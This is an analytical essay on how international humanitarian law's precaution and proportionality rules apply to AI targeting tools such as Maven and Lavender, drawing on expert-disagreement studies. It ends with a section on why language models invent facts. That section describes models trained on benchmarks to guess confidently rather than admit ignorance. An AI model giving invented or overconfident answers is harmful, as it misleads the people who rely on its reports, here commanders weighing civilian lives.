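Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies at every stage, because careless identification would undo careful legal work. Aircraft hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because planners mistook it for another building, not because they thought an embassy was a lawful target.

Wolf finds few signs that armed forces use or plan to use software for legal qualification, so the people who do it owe the same care as before. Their mistakes would still affect every later step. If they wrongly count an armed group's tax collectors as fighters, even a perfect classifier will label every tax collector a fighter.

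A force has to choose a method of classification. If human analysts are slower than software but mistake fewer civilians for fighters, using the analysts is a possible precaution. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to make more mistakes than people, so a force needs error rates for both before it can choose responsibly.

The user must also choose the features that mark someone as a target. A program might detect the conduct that makes a person targetable, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Otherwise it relies on proxies, such as a uniform, which is usually a strong one, or frequent changes of phone or address, which are weak ones that a program can combine into a score. Wolf suggests first measuring how often the combination marks civilians as targets. If that happens extremely often and reviewers don't correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

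Next, the user has to choose a minimum score. In one of Wolf's examples, people who show every feature are real targets 99% of the time, but only half of the real targets show every feature. Accepting people who show 90% of the features would add more fighters to the list, but also more civilians.

Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two quantities that can differ greatly: the share of civilians whom the system marks, and the share of marked people who are civilians. Suppose that 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are fighters, and a program marks 900 of them along with 1% of the civilians. It then marks 990 civilians, who make up more than half of its list, even though the developer can truthfully report that it wrongly marks only 1% of civilians. A commander needs to know the share of marked people who are civilians, which rises as fighters become rarer in the population.

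A human reviewer can judge whether a result looks right, or check something that the program did not use. With Lavender, an Israeli system said to have scored residents of Gaza, reviewers reportedly checked whether the person was male. Information that the program did not use gives the reviewer independent evidence, but it helps only if it distinguishes fighters from the civilians whom the program tends to mistake for fighters.

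Identification often depends on different data from classification, such as a phone signal or a face, so it has its own error rate. If a fighter lends his phone to his brother, a program that follows the phone may place the fighter in his brother's house. An attack there would hit the wrong person even though the fighter was correctly classified.

What a program can recognise also depends on how its developers trained it. For example, an image program may distinguish six kinds of army truck but have no category for ambulances. Devitt (2022) warns that if engineers spend most of their time labelling military targets and little on protected objects, the system will not prioritise seeing or protecting civilians.

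### Choosing the means, the time and the target

A machine is well suited to comparing options it already has. For the workshop beside the apartment block, a program could calculate the expected casualties for every hour of the week and, if the staff has listed three suitable weapons, compare those too. The comparison is only as good as the estimates behind it, but it would at least stop a tired planner from overlooking the daytime option.

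A program that only ranks bombs and attack times would miss many useful precautions. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a unit in Afghanistan that stopped raiding homes to catch fighters and carried out a census with local forces, which also exposed fighters hiding among the population. Another unit placed snipers in advance so that it would not need to call air strikes on buildings when it came under fire. A force can also move a checkpoint away from a bend in the road to give soldiers and drivers more time to react.

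In 2022, Lewis and Ilachinski judged such problems too complex and open-ended for AI. Language models can now propose tactics in plain language. Devitt describes a model that would suggest new tactics within limits on personnel, equipment, time and rules of engagement, with a person weighing each suggestion. This partly answers the objection that a machine searches only the options it receives. But a model still can't suggest using a friendly unit two streets away if it has no data on that unit, and its list may look complete to hurried staff.

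The duty to choose the target that poses the least danger to civilians is harder still. Software could list every bridge on a supply route and count the homes near each one. Someone must then decide whether destroying one bridge would bring about the same advantage as destroying another, which depends on the enemy's plans and the rest of the campaign. A system that receives one target at a time can't make this comparison.

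### Warning civilians

People may miss or misunderstand a warning that a force has sent. Lewis and Ilachinski report that soldiers at checkpoints waved at drivers, who often did not notice them in dusty conditions. Some soldiers used green lasers as a warning, but drivers took green as a signal to go, and soldiers fired at them when they did not stop. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots after a few had injured civilians. Civilian harm then increased because the soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

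A language model could quickly draft a warning in several languages, and it might flag a green light as a poor signal for "stop". Only a trial with local drivers would show whether they can see the light through the dust. After a warning about a building or district, phone data could help estimate how many people have left, although it would miss people without phones.

Civilians who stay after an evacuation order keep their protection. Lewis and Ilachinski mention confirmed cases in which families hid in buildings during heavy fighting while the military believed no civilians were there. A planner that automatically sets its population estimate to zero after an evacuation order would make the same mistake.

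### Cancelling or suspending an attack

The most promising uses of AI come late in the process, when a crew is watching the target and conditions can change quickly. Lewis and Ilachinski propose four alerts as starting points:

- People have just arrived near the target.
- The scene has changed since the estimate, for example because more cars are parked outside a house.
- The vehicle on the screen is no longer the one that the crew was following.
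- A protected symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, is visible.

Each alert addresses a known weakness. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, which makes it easier to miss someone walking towards the target. In Afghanistan, forces learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. Symbols are easy to miss because infrared cameras make colours hard to distinguish, though a program that receives only the infrared picture would have the same difficulty. A symbol may also be a deception, so the alert should lead to a closer look and not be treated as conclusive.

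These tasks are narrow enough to measure. Reviewers can watch recordings and count the arrivals the program missed and the false alarms it raised. Timing matters too, because an alert three seconds before impact is useless if the crew needs ten seconds to steer the weapon away.

Lewis and Ilachinski applied their proposals to a US drone strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021. The military thought the driver it was targeting was a suicide bomber, but he was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. An arrival alert might have drawn attention to the family in the courtyard and triggered a pause. A map of civilian sites might have shown that one of the driver's stops that day was an aid organisation's office. The US military counted visits to suspected enemy sites as evidence of a threat, but had no matching process for visits that suggested there was none.

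This is a plausible reconstruction, but the authors chose the remedies knowing what had gone wrong, and they did not run any program on the footage. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2025) notes that, according to the Air Force's inspector general, a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake. An arrival detector would have had to work with the same video.

### Whether such tools have worked

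In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no militaries seeking to field equipment because it would reduce civilian harm. The nearest example was Australia, whose forces had tested the recognition of protected symbols in field experiments. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the experiments showed the function was useful, but give no error rates. They also mention C2IMERA, a US Air Force coordination program that helped staff manage the 2021 evacuation from Kabul. It used very little AI and was used there to help move people safely, so it provides little evidence about preventing mistaken strikes.

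Their best-documented success did not depend on AI. In 2009 a team led by CNA analysed incidents in Afghanistan, and commanders changed the rules for air strikes and checkpoints on its advice. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year and kept falling. CNA was assessing the effect of its own advice, and other conditions in the war may have changed, but the result suggests that finding the causes of harm can save lives even without new technology.

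Militaries have been much quicker to field AI that finds targets. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017, uses computer vision to detect people, vehicles and other objects. According to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), its successor supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that a detector like Maven's could warn crews about civilians, but the same ability can also put civilians at risk. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection did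 not establish who was inside, but the commander treated the vehicle as a threat.

The available figures from Somalia don't show a benefit either. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's comparison of the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Much of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but deaths per strike also rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

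Maven may not have caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there previously had to meet a near-certainty standard. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures therefore can't isolate Maven's effect, but they don't support the claim that it made strikes safer for civilians. They also provide little evidence about an arrival alert, which would use the technology differently.

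### How much checking is feasible

Wolf treats a precaution as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, danger to troops or missed targets. The error rate is therefore legally important. If two in ten people on a target list are civilians, a check that halves the error rate spares one person in every ten on the list. If the rate is already one in 100, halving it spares one in 200. Other things being equal, a less accurate system therefore needs more checking. But a machine can't settle what is feasible by counting alone, because someone still has to weigh lives against the military drawbacks.

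An attacker's own choices can limit how much checking is feasible. Suppose five reviewers each work eight hours a day and receive 100 proposed targets a day, which gives them 24 minutes per target. If a new system proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 2.4 minutes per target. The commander might then say that longer checks are not feasible, although the shortage of time comes from the decision to review so many targets with so few people.

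Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party can't deliberately shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time to justify missing precautions. This seems right when the attacker sets the pace, but it is less persuasive when troops are under fire and have to respond within seconds.

An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* addresses the same complaint about Israel's use of AI and reports the military's reply that its standard procedures still include steps to confirm that a target is military and to minimise incidental harm. Such procedures matter, but they don't show that reviewers have enough time to follow them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised this concern about AI targeting generally at a Washington hearing in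 September 2026.

Speed can also leave more time for precautions. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. There was no urgent need to fire, so the crew moved to get a better view and saw that the two were children. Software can save time, but the commander decides whether to use it for second looks like this one or for more targets.

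Governments make similar choices about staff. Turse reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 people in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. With fewer specialists, some checks become less practical for a commander at the time of an attack, even if the state could have kept those specialists.

### Precautions before and during the weighing

Dorsey argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) that constant care and precautions "must be exhausted before and during proportionality assessments". This is because precautions change what the commander has to weigh. In the workshop case, the commander should first move the attack to the daytime if that is feasible, then look for ways to reduce the 4 casualties expected by day, and only then judge whether the remaining harm is excessive.

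Precautions still apply during the proportionality weighing because the facts can change while the commander is deciding. If new images show a school bus outside the block, the staff has to return to timing and verification before it continues the weighing. Dorsey therefore regards proportionality as a final safeguard for harm that feasible precautions can't prevent, and fears that numerical tools encourage staff to ask whether a casualty figure is acceptable before asking how to reduce it.

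The law requires only feasible precautions, so "exhausted" can't mean that planners must try every conceivable one. The order also can't be perfectly strict, since deciding what is feasible already involves weighing civilian lives against military disadvantages. But Dorsey identifies a real design risk, which software could counter as well as cause. The software could be set to hide a proportionality assessment until the staff has recorded which alternatives it considered and why it rejected them. Someone could then examine those reasons, though the record wouldn't prove they were good.

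### Whether a better tool creates a duty to use it

Article 57 does not name any technology. ICRC's *Algorithms of war* (2023) explains that commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources available to them at the time. Wolf quotes the Yugoslavia tribunal as saying that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

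If a drone already carries a reliable arrival detector that takes the crew almost no effort to use, the benefit to civilians would outweigh the burden of using it. Under Wolf's test, using it would therefore be feasible and so required. By the same reasoning, the law may require a commander to use slower human analysts instead of a machine if they make fewer mistakes and there is time for them to do the work.

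It is less clear whether a state must buy a tool it does not have. Feasibility depends on the resources a force has, so a state could avoid a stricter standard by never acquiring better equipment. The duty to set up an effective intelligence system suggests that some preparation is compulsory, but it doesn't settle how much a state must spend or what it must buy.

Either duty also depends on evidence that the tool helps. A detector that misses one arrival in three could still help if crews keep watching for arrivals themselves, but it could do harm if they rely on it and stop looking. To decide whether commanders must use it, a military would need to compare crews with and without the detector on the same recordings and count the civilians each group missed.

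## Proportionality: how people judge excess, and whether a machine could

When a staff has taken every feasible precaution and still expects an attack to kill civilians, the commander must decide whether those deaths would be excessive. A later count of the dead cannot settle that question, so a machine's judgments can only be checked against those of competent people. Researchers have found that such people disagree widely.

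### How experts and officers judge

Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, asked academic experts, military officers and laypeople how much incidental harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they surveyed 289 academics in law and the ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 US citizens.

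The researchers used three tests of reliability. *Convergence* means that experts who receive the same facts reach similar answers. *Sensitivity* means that answers change when a relevant fact changes. For example, people accept more harm when the target is more important. *Robustness* means that answers stay the same when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the wording of the question.

Academics and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the laypeople, and they understood the principle in the abstract. But Statman and colleagues found that neither group reached reasonable convergence. Among both academics and officers, Americans differed markedly from non-Americans, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. The team had hoped experts would supply a coefficient for converting a target's military value into a permitted number of civilian deaths,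 but Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

People can pass the sensitivity test and still fail on convergence. Suppose one officer would accept up to 2 civilian deaths to destroy a minor target and up to 10 for a major one, while another would accept up to 20 and 100. Both accept five times as much harm for the major target, but if attacking the major target would kill 15 civilians, the first officer would refuse and the second would approve.

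### Facts and politics

An earlier experiment measured sensitivity and one possible source of bias. For *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon recruited 331 Israeli legal experts, about half of them master's students in law. Each read one of 16 versions of a military plan to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza and judged whether it was proportional. The versions combined four goals with four levels of risk to other people. Each figure below compares one version with the one a step before it.

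| Change in the plan | Change in the probability of a "proportional" verdict | Could this be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents an attack instead of punishing one | +20.0 percentage points | Unlikely |
| The attack it prevents would be severe | −1.2 | Yes |
| The target is a senior figure | +7.6 | Yes |
| Arresting the suspects is not feasible | +13.6 | Possibly |
| Their car is outside the city, away from bystanders | +23.7 | Unlikely |
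| They are on a motorcycle, so there is less room for other passengers | +1.9 | Yes |

The lawyers cared whether the killing would prevent violence or only punish it, and whether bystanders were near. They did not respond reliably to the severity of the attack that the killing would prevent, although that is central to the military advantage. The researchers acknowledge that unclear wording or too small a sample may explain this.

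Political views made a larger difference than any of these facts. Hawks judged a given plan proportional 90.9% of the time, people in the political centre 78.1%, and doves 52.1%. Hawks and doves adjusted their answers to the facts by similar amounts, but hawks started out more likely to judge a plan proportional. The researchers could not assign politics at random, so the link between politics and judgment is a correlation. They also asked about hypothetical cases in a single, bitterly contested policy area, and they suspect politics would matter somewhat less in real decisions.

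The researchers also scored each plan by a stricter, more structured standard, which required a worthy goal, effectiveness, the least harmful practical means and an acceptable balance. Approval fell by at least 24 percentage points, but the answers did not become more responsive to the facts or less closely tied to politics. This suggests that an on-screen checklist may not neutralise a commander's politics.

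The political gap extends beyond lawyers and Gaza. Petrova (2026), in *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*, describes six studies of thousands of Israelis and Americans, led by the psychologist Julia Elad-Strenger. In most of them, participants gave the largest number of unintended civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on an enemy headquarters in a populated area. People on the right gave higher numbers than people on the left, even when the countries were fictional and participants imagined themselves as neutral observers. In the last study, participants saw data suggesting that their own political side was either more or less tolerant of civilian deaths. This changed what they believed about their side, but not the number they would accept themselves. If these limits come from deeply held values, more information about the target won't bring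 people closer to agreement.

People's judgments also depend on what they know about the victim. In *What I don't know can hurt you*, Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024) asked 2,204 people across five experiments whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target if the bomb would also kill a bystander. More than twice as many people approved when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew the person was an innocent civilian. Trained officers might be quicker than the public to apply the legal presumption that an unidentified person is a civilian, but a screen that labels someone "unidentified" could still make a strike easier to accept.

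*In Bello Proportionality* (de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022), a later philosophical article, concluded that disagreement this wide casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It proposed looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person rather than from a rule or a result. Amichai Cohen, a legal scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, argued that if nobody can agree on the number, the law should concentrate on what a force does before deciding to attack and how it investigates the harm afterwards.

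Dorsey notes in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Two commanders can therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions about the same attack. But the rule gives less protection as the range of conclusions that count as reasonable widens.

### The case for a machine

If a commander's answer varies with nationality and politics, a program that always treats the same facts in the same way may look like a fairer judge. The argument for using one has four premises:

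1. Software can estimate the civilian harm.
2. Software can put the military advantage on a scale.
3. A fixed rule, or a function learned from past judgments, can compare the two.
4. Giving the same answer every time is an improvement on what people do.

If all four hold, a machine could judge excess at least as well as a commander.

Researchers have already designed such systems. *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that weighs expected harm against expected advantage. *Agent-Based Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Maathuis) uses a simulation of many interacting units. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers) outlines a hypothetical targeting system that combines learning from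 data with explicit legal knowledge. It is clearly possible to write a program that outputs "excessive" or "not excessive", but whether anyone should believe the output depends on the premises.

### One number for harm

No one has properly checked current estimates of civilian casualties against real outcomes. Even a program that could forecast casualties perfectly would still need to combine deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and the Protocol does not specify how much each should count relative to the others.

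Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, argue that incidental harm to a child must weigh more than the same harm to an adult. Suppose a programmer accepts this and counts each child as two adults. An attack expected to kill four adults and three children then scores 10 instead of 7. Choosing that weight is a moral and legal decision, and a commander who sees only the total may not know that the programmer made it.

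A single average also hides how the harm might occur. Take three invented strikes with the same military advantage:

| Strike | What could happen | Average deaths | Chance that no civilian dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 people will certainly die | 3 | 0% |
| B | 10% chance that 30 people die | 10% × 30 = 3 | 90% |
| C | 3% chance that 100 people die | 3% × 100 = 3 | 97% |

A program that compares averages would treat these strikes as the same, even though B and C would each kill either nobody or many people, and never exactly three.

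The average is useful for estimating the total over a long campaign. A hundred strikes like A or a hundred like B would kill about 300 people. But over ten strikes, the difference is still large. Ten strikes like A would kill 30 people, while ten independent strikes like B have a 35% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing at least 60.

The Protocol's phrase "may be expected" does not settle how to treat the three strikes. On one reading, the expected harm is the average, so A, B and C are equally lawful. On another, a commander who foresees a one-in-ten chance of 30 deaths must also ask whether 30 deaths would be excessive. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* notes that a leading 2006 ruling on targeted killings by Israel's Supreme Court also left unclear how decision-makers should handle uncertainty about the military and humanitarian results.

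The spread of outcomes also matters for precautions. Suppose the 10% in strike B is the chance that 30 people are sheltering in a basement. If an hour's observation would settle whether they are there, the staff could call off the attack if they are and strike if the building is empty, reducing the expected deaths from three to zero. Observation would not save the three people in strike A. A planner that reports only "3" for both strikes would not show the staff that observing first could prevent the deaths in B.

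Harm and advantage can also depend on each other. An enemy commander might be home on half of all evenings, in a house where a strike would kill everyone inside. In one case, a family of six is home only when he is. In another, the family is home only when he is away. A strike on a random evening would kill an average of three civilians and have a 50% chance of killing the commander in both cases. But in the second case, civilians would die only when the strike brought no military gain, and checking that the commander is home would prevent all of those deaths. A program that estimates harm and advantage separately and then compares the two averages would rate both strikes the same.

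### Advantage and the commander's plan

Military advantage can't be counted the way deaths can. A bridge may be vital on the night enemy reserves need to cross it and almost worthless by morning. Its value as a target also depends on what the attacker intends to do next, since destroying it could be a disadvantage if friendly troops are going to advance over it. To judge advantage, a machine would need the commander's plan, an estimate of the enemy's plan and a forecast of how the two will interact.

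Software can rank targets if it has that information, but a ranking isn't enough. To compare advantage with deaths, a program needs to know how much more valuable one target is than another, and how many deaths each amount of value can justify. In the simplest version, it would call an attack excessive if

expected deaths > *k* × advantage score

where *k* is the number of deaths allowed per point of advantage. Suppose a target scores 80 and the staff expects 10 deaths. If *k* is 0.1, the limit is 8 deaths and the attack is excessive. If *k* is 0.2, the limit is 16 and the attack passes. This is the coefficient that Statman and colleagues hoped experts could supply. A more elaborate formula could spread the same choice over many settings, but someone would still have to make it.

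The score is also easy to influence. An officer who wants the strike can raise it from 80 to 100, and nobody can check the number against a physical measurement. Dorsey offers a warning from the Vietnam War, when the US military used a data-driven system to measure how far it had pacified the countryside. The system was statistically innovative, but subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined it, and it failed to reflect actual conditions there.

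People can compare harm and advantage even if, as some philosophers and lawyers say, the two are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure both. They make similar comparisons when they weigh a higher salary against a longer journey to work. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues found that legal experts with different politics adjusted their verdicts to the facts in fairly uniform ways, and took this to mean that incommensurability is a less serious practical problem than one might expect. Their experiment supports the idea that experts agree that more bystanders make an attack worse, but it offers little evidence that they agree on how many are too many, which is much harder.

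### Learning from people who disagree

A developer could try to avoid choosing *k* by training a program on human judgments. The program might predict those judgments quite well. In the Israeli experiment, the goal and the risk to bystanders each seemed to affect verdicts, with no sign that the effect of one depended on the level of the other, and a simple function can fit that pattern.

It is hard to decide whose judgments a program should learn from. A program trained on the hawks' judgments would approve far more plans than one trained on the doves', and the results of one trained on everyone's would depend on the mix of hawks and doves in the sample. Averaging doesn't solve this. If half of a panel would accept at most 5 deaths and the other half would accept 45, the average is 25, a limit that nobody on the panel thinks is right.

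People who write tests for language models face the same problem. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of military law and doctrine, includes a question about a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. The question is a fair test of the rule, but it leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive, so a model can answer correctly without being able to judge whether any particular attack is proportionate.

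A trained program could still be useful in cases where nearly everyone agrees. If 99 of 100 experienced officers would refuse to kill 50 civilians to destroy one replaceable truck, a program could learn to object to such a strike, and might catch a typing error or a tired officer's mistake. Hard cases, where a commander most wants advice, have no agreed answers for a program to learn from.

### What consistency is worth

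Consistency matters because people in similar danger should get similar protection. It is hard to defend a system in which their lives depend on the nationality or politics of the officer on duty. A government can also inspect a program's rule and change it everywhere at once, which would be much harder with the habits of a thousand officers.

But a program can be consistently wrong. Suppose the right limit for a certain kind of target is 10 deaths, and a program sets it at 15. It will approve every such attack expected to kill between 11 and 15 people. If officers decide instead, and four in ten of them make the same mistake, they will approve only four in ten of those attacks, and their colleagues may object to some. The program could easily do better than the officers if someone corrected its limit, but because the experts disagree, there is no agreed way to find the right one.

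When experienced advisers disagree, the commander learns that the case is hard and may look for another way to achieve the objective. A program that gives one answer with no sign of dissent removes that warning. Its consistency is therefore an improvement only if its answers are roughly right, and consistency isn't evidence that they are.

### Limits written into software

In some proposals, people set the limits in advance so that the machine doesn't have to judge excess. In the late 2000s, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. This software would check each planned use of force against constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and block any that broke them. It would also look for the option with the least incidental harm and compare that harm with the amount allowed for a target of that military importance.

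The legal scholar Michael Schmitt and a co-author suggested in 2013 that autonomous weapons could build on existing procedures for estimating collateral damage. People would set a conservative maximum for each kind of target and adjust it as circumstances changed. The philosopher Zając also considers preset levels of acceptable harm in a review of three possible solutions to the proportionality problem for autonomous weapons. Under all these proposals, people still choose *k*, but before they know the details of the attack.

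Such a limit differs from a casualty threshold, which determines only who may approve a strike. Suppose the threshold is 10 expected civilian deaths. A local commander would have the authority to decide on an attack expected to kill 5 civilians to destroy a replaceable truck, but approving it would very likely be unlawful. An attack expected to kill 12 civilians to disable a headquarters directing an imminent assault would need a more senior officer's approval, but it may well be lawful. If a defence ministry lowered the threshold to zero, both attacks would need that approval, but their lawfulness would not change.

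A threshold accounts for the harm but not the advantage. If a program displays a green light for every strike below the threshold, the light can correctly indicate that a strike is within the user's authority, but not that it is proportionate.

A limit for each kind of target comes closer to the legal test because it includes a rough value for the advantage, but it is still a poor guide to individual attacks. A tank leading an assault on a town may be worth far more than the same model broken down in a village. If planners set the limit with the first tank in mind, the program could approve an unlawful attack on the second. To prevent that, they would have to set the limit for the least valuable tank the program might encounter, which would block some lawful attacks on more valuable ones.

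This suggests that such software could be used only to block attacks or refer them to a person, while an attack within the limit would still need the full legal judgment. If the limit were set too low, the attacker would miss some opportunities, but a commander could review them. The danger is that busy staff will come to treat attacks that aren't blocked as approved.

### What numbers do to legal judgment

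The Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023) presents an article by the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock, who argues that systems recommending an answer on proportionality are not fit for purpose. Woodcock had earlier tried to formalise the rule, helping to write the 2022 weighting model.

Woodcock argues that proportionality requires a judgment about one particular attack, made by someone who understands its military setting and can value human life. A machine-learning system instead compares the attack with patterns in its training data, so a system trained on a hundred strikes near bridges may miss a fact that makes the next bridge different.

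Commanders also learn from earlier cases, and Dorsey recommends training them with comparisons drawn from past attacks, so reasoning from precedent can't in itself disqualify a machine. Language models have also weakened the point about context since Woodcock wrote, because they can discuss the particular facts of an attack in plain language, including facts that no formula covers. Dorsey doubts that this resolves the problem, and cites studies in which such models missed subtle contextual meanings.

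Woodcock also makes an argument that doesn't depend on how capable the software is. Asking whether machines could "comply better" than people treats the law as a rule about results alone. Woodcock thinks the proportionality rule also requires a certain quality of decision-making from a person who remains responsible. On this view, a commander who signs whatever a perfect program recommends has not done what the law requires, even if any wiser commander would have made the same decision. This won't persuade someone who cares only about how many civilians die. But without an agreed measure of the right result, it is also hard to show that a program gets better results, which makes the quality of the decision more important.

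Dorsey is mainly concerned with how numbers affect the people who see them. People tend to stay close to the first figure they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. If the first estimate for a strike is 12 deaths and the staff reduces it to 8, the commander may consider the problem solved without asking whether 8 is still excessive. Dorsey argues that casualty thresholds can have the same effect, because a fixed number shapes what commanders regard as acceptable.

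Gunneflo and Noll (2023), in *Technologies of Decision Support and Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*, look for the cause in the law as well as in the machines. They argue that proportionality has grown from an area of discretion within particular rules into a "master norm" of compromise that helps new technologies gain acceptance as lawful. In their view, it suits AI especially well because both build on cost-benefit analysis and encourage people to turn the world into data. If they are right, keeping a person in charge won't be enough to stop the judgment from becoming arithmetic, because that person may already think in costs and benefits. A related argument, in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, is that military AI is making the vaguer parts of targeting law more mechanical.

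Judging without numbers is also risky. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Problem with Proportionality in War* summarises the work of Slovic and Cohen, who describe how a life that seems precious when it alone is at risk feels less important as part of a larger tragedy. They also argue that when national security appears to conflict with saving lives, people almost always choose security because that choice is easier to defend. To reduce such biases, they recommend decision analysis, a set of structured techniques for comparing options. Seeing the figure 30 on a screen can at least remind a commander that 30 deaths are ten times as many as three, even if they don't feel ten times as bad. In the Israeli experiment, structured questions did not weaken the influence of politics, which is a reason for caution, but the experiment did not test the techniques Slovic and Cohen recommend.

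### Machines that estimate and people who weigh

Many people who have thought about this would have software forecast the harm and a person decide whether it is excessive. Dorsey accepts a version of this view, holding that software can inform the judgment but never replace it. This division fits the evidence fairly well, because it gives software the forecast, which people can check against outcomes, at least in principle.

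Forecasting harm can't be cleanly separated from weighing it, because whoever designs the forecast decides whether to count injuries, how far ahead to look for deaths from a damaged hospital, and which outcomes are too unlikely to show. The same forecast can appear as "3 expected deaths" or as "a 10% chance of 30 deaths". Both are correct, but a commander might reasonably react to them differently. So the person who weighs the harm needs to see the range of outcomes and the main assumptions, and be able to ask what would change them.

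Software could also leave room for independent judgment by asking the commander to describe the advantage, and to write down the most civilian harm it could justify, before any estimate appears. That would make it harder to anchor on the machine's figure, and would leave a record of whether the commander's limit rose after seeing the estimate. The software might also show how a panel of officers had divided over similar attacks, so that the commander can see when a case is hard. Neither idea has experimental support so far, and neither would supply the missing coefficient. If the commander sets a limit of 4 deaths and the forecast is a 10% chance of 30, the average of 3 is within the limit but the worst case is far above it, and the commander still has to decide which of them matters.

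## How invented facts and misplaced confidence enter a strike plan

A commander who weighs expected deaths against military advantage relies on claims from other people or machines, such as how many people live in an apartment block and whether they have left. Machine planners get these claims wrong in different ways, depending on how they work.

Detectors and other classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, so their typical mistake is to choose the wrong one, such as "army truck" for an ambulance. Language models can misclassify too, but because they write free text, they can also add a time, a vehicle or a witness that appears nowhere in the data. Some writers call both problems hallucination. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, uses the term whenever an AI system finds patterns or objects that do not exist, and warns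 that this could lead forces to target civilians.

The difference matters when checking the output. A tester can set out every mistake a detector could make in one table, with the true labels down the side and the reported labels across the top, and count each kind. This isn't possible for a language model, because nobody can list every sentence it might write. The two kinds of error can also combine, as when a detector reports "truck, 62%" and a language model summarises this as "a truck is parked outside", leaving out the uncertainty.

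### Why language models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confabulation to two stages of a model's development. In the first, pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Their argument is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any language model can serve as a true-or-false classifier: give it a statement, look at the probability it assigns to that text, and count the statement as valid if the probability is above a cutoff. They tested this idea mathematically on an equal mix of valid statements and plausible errors, and proved that, roughly,

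share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified

The exact bound subtracts two terms. Both are small when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text well. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Misclassification is worst for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The number of people in a particular apartment block on a particular night is also an arbitrary fact, and the training text almost certainly doesn't contain it.

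In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model and compare it with its rivals on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores none. Developers who aim for high scores therefore end up with models that guess. Human feedback can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this preference on to the model.

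Nothing in principle prevents a planner from leaving a field blank when it has no data, though some researchers think hallucination can never be fully eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements.

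### Measuring confidence

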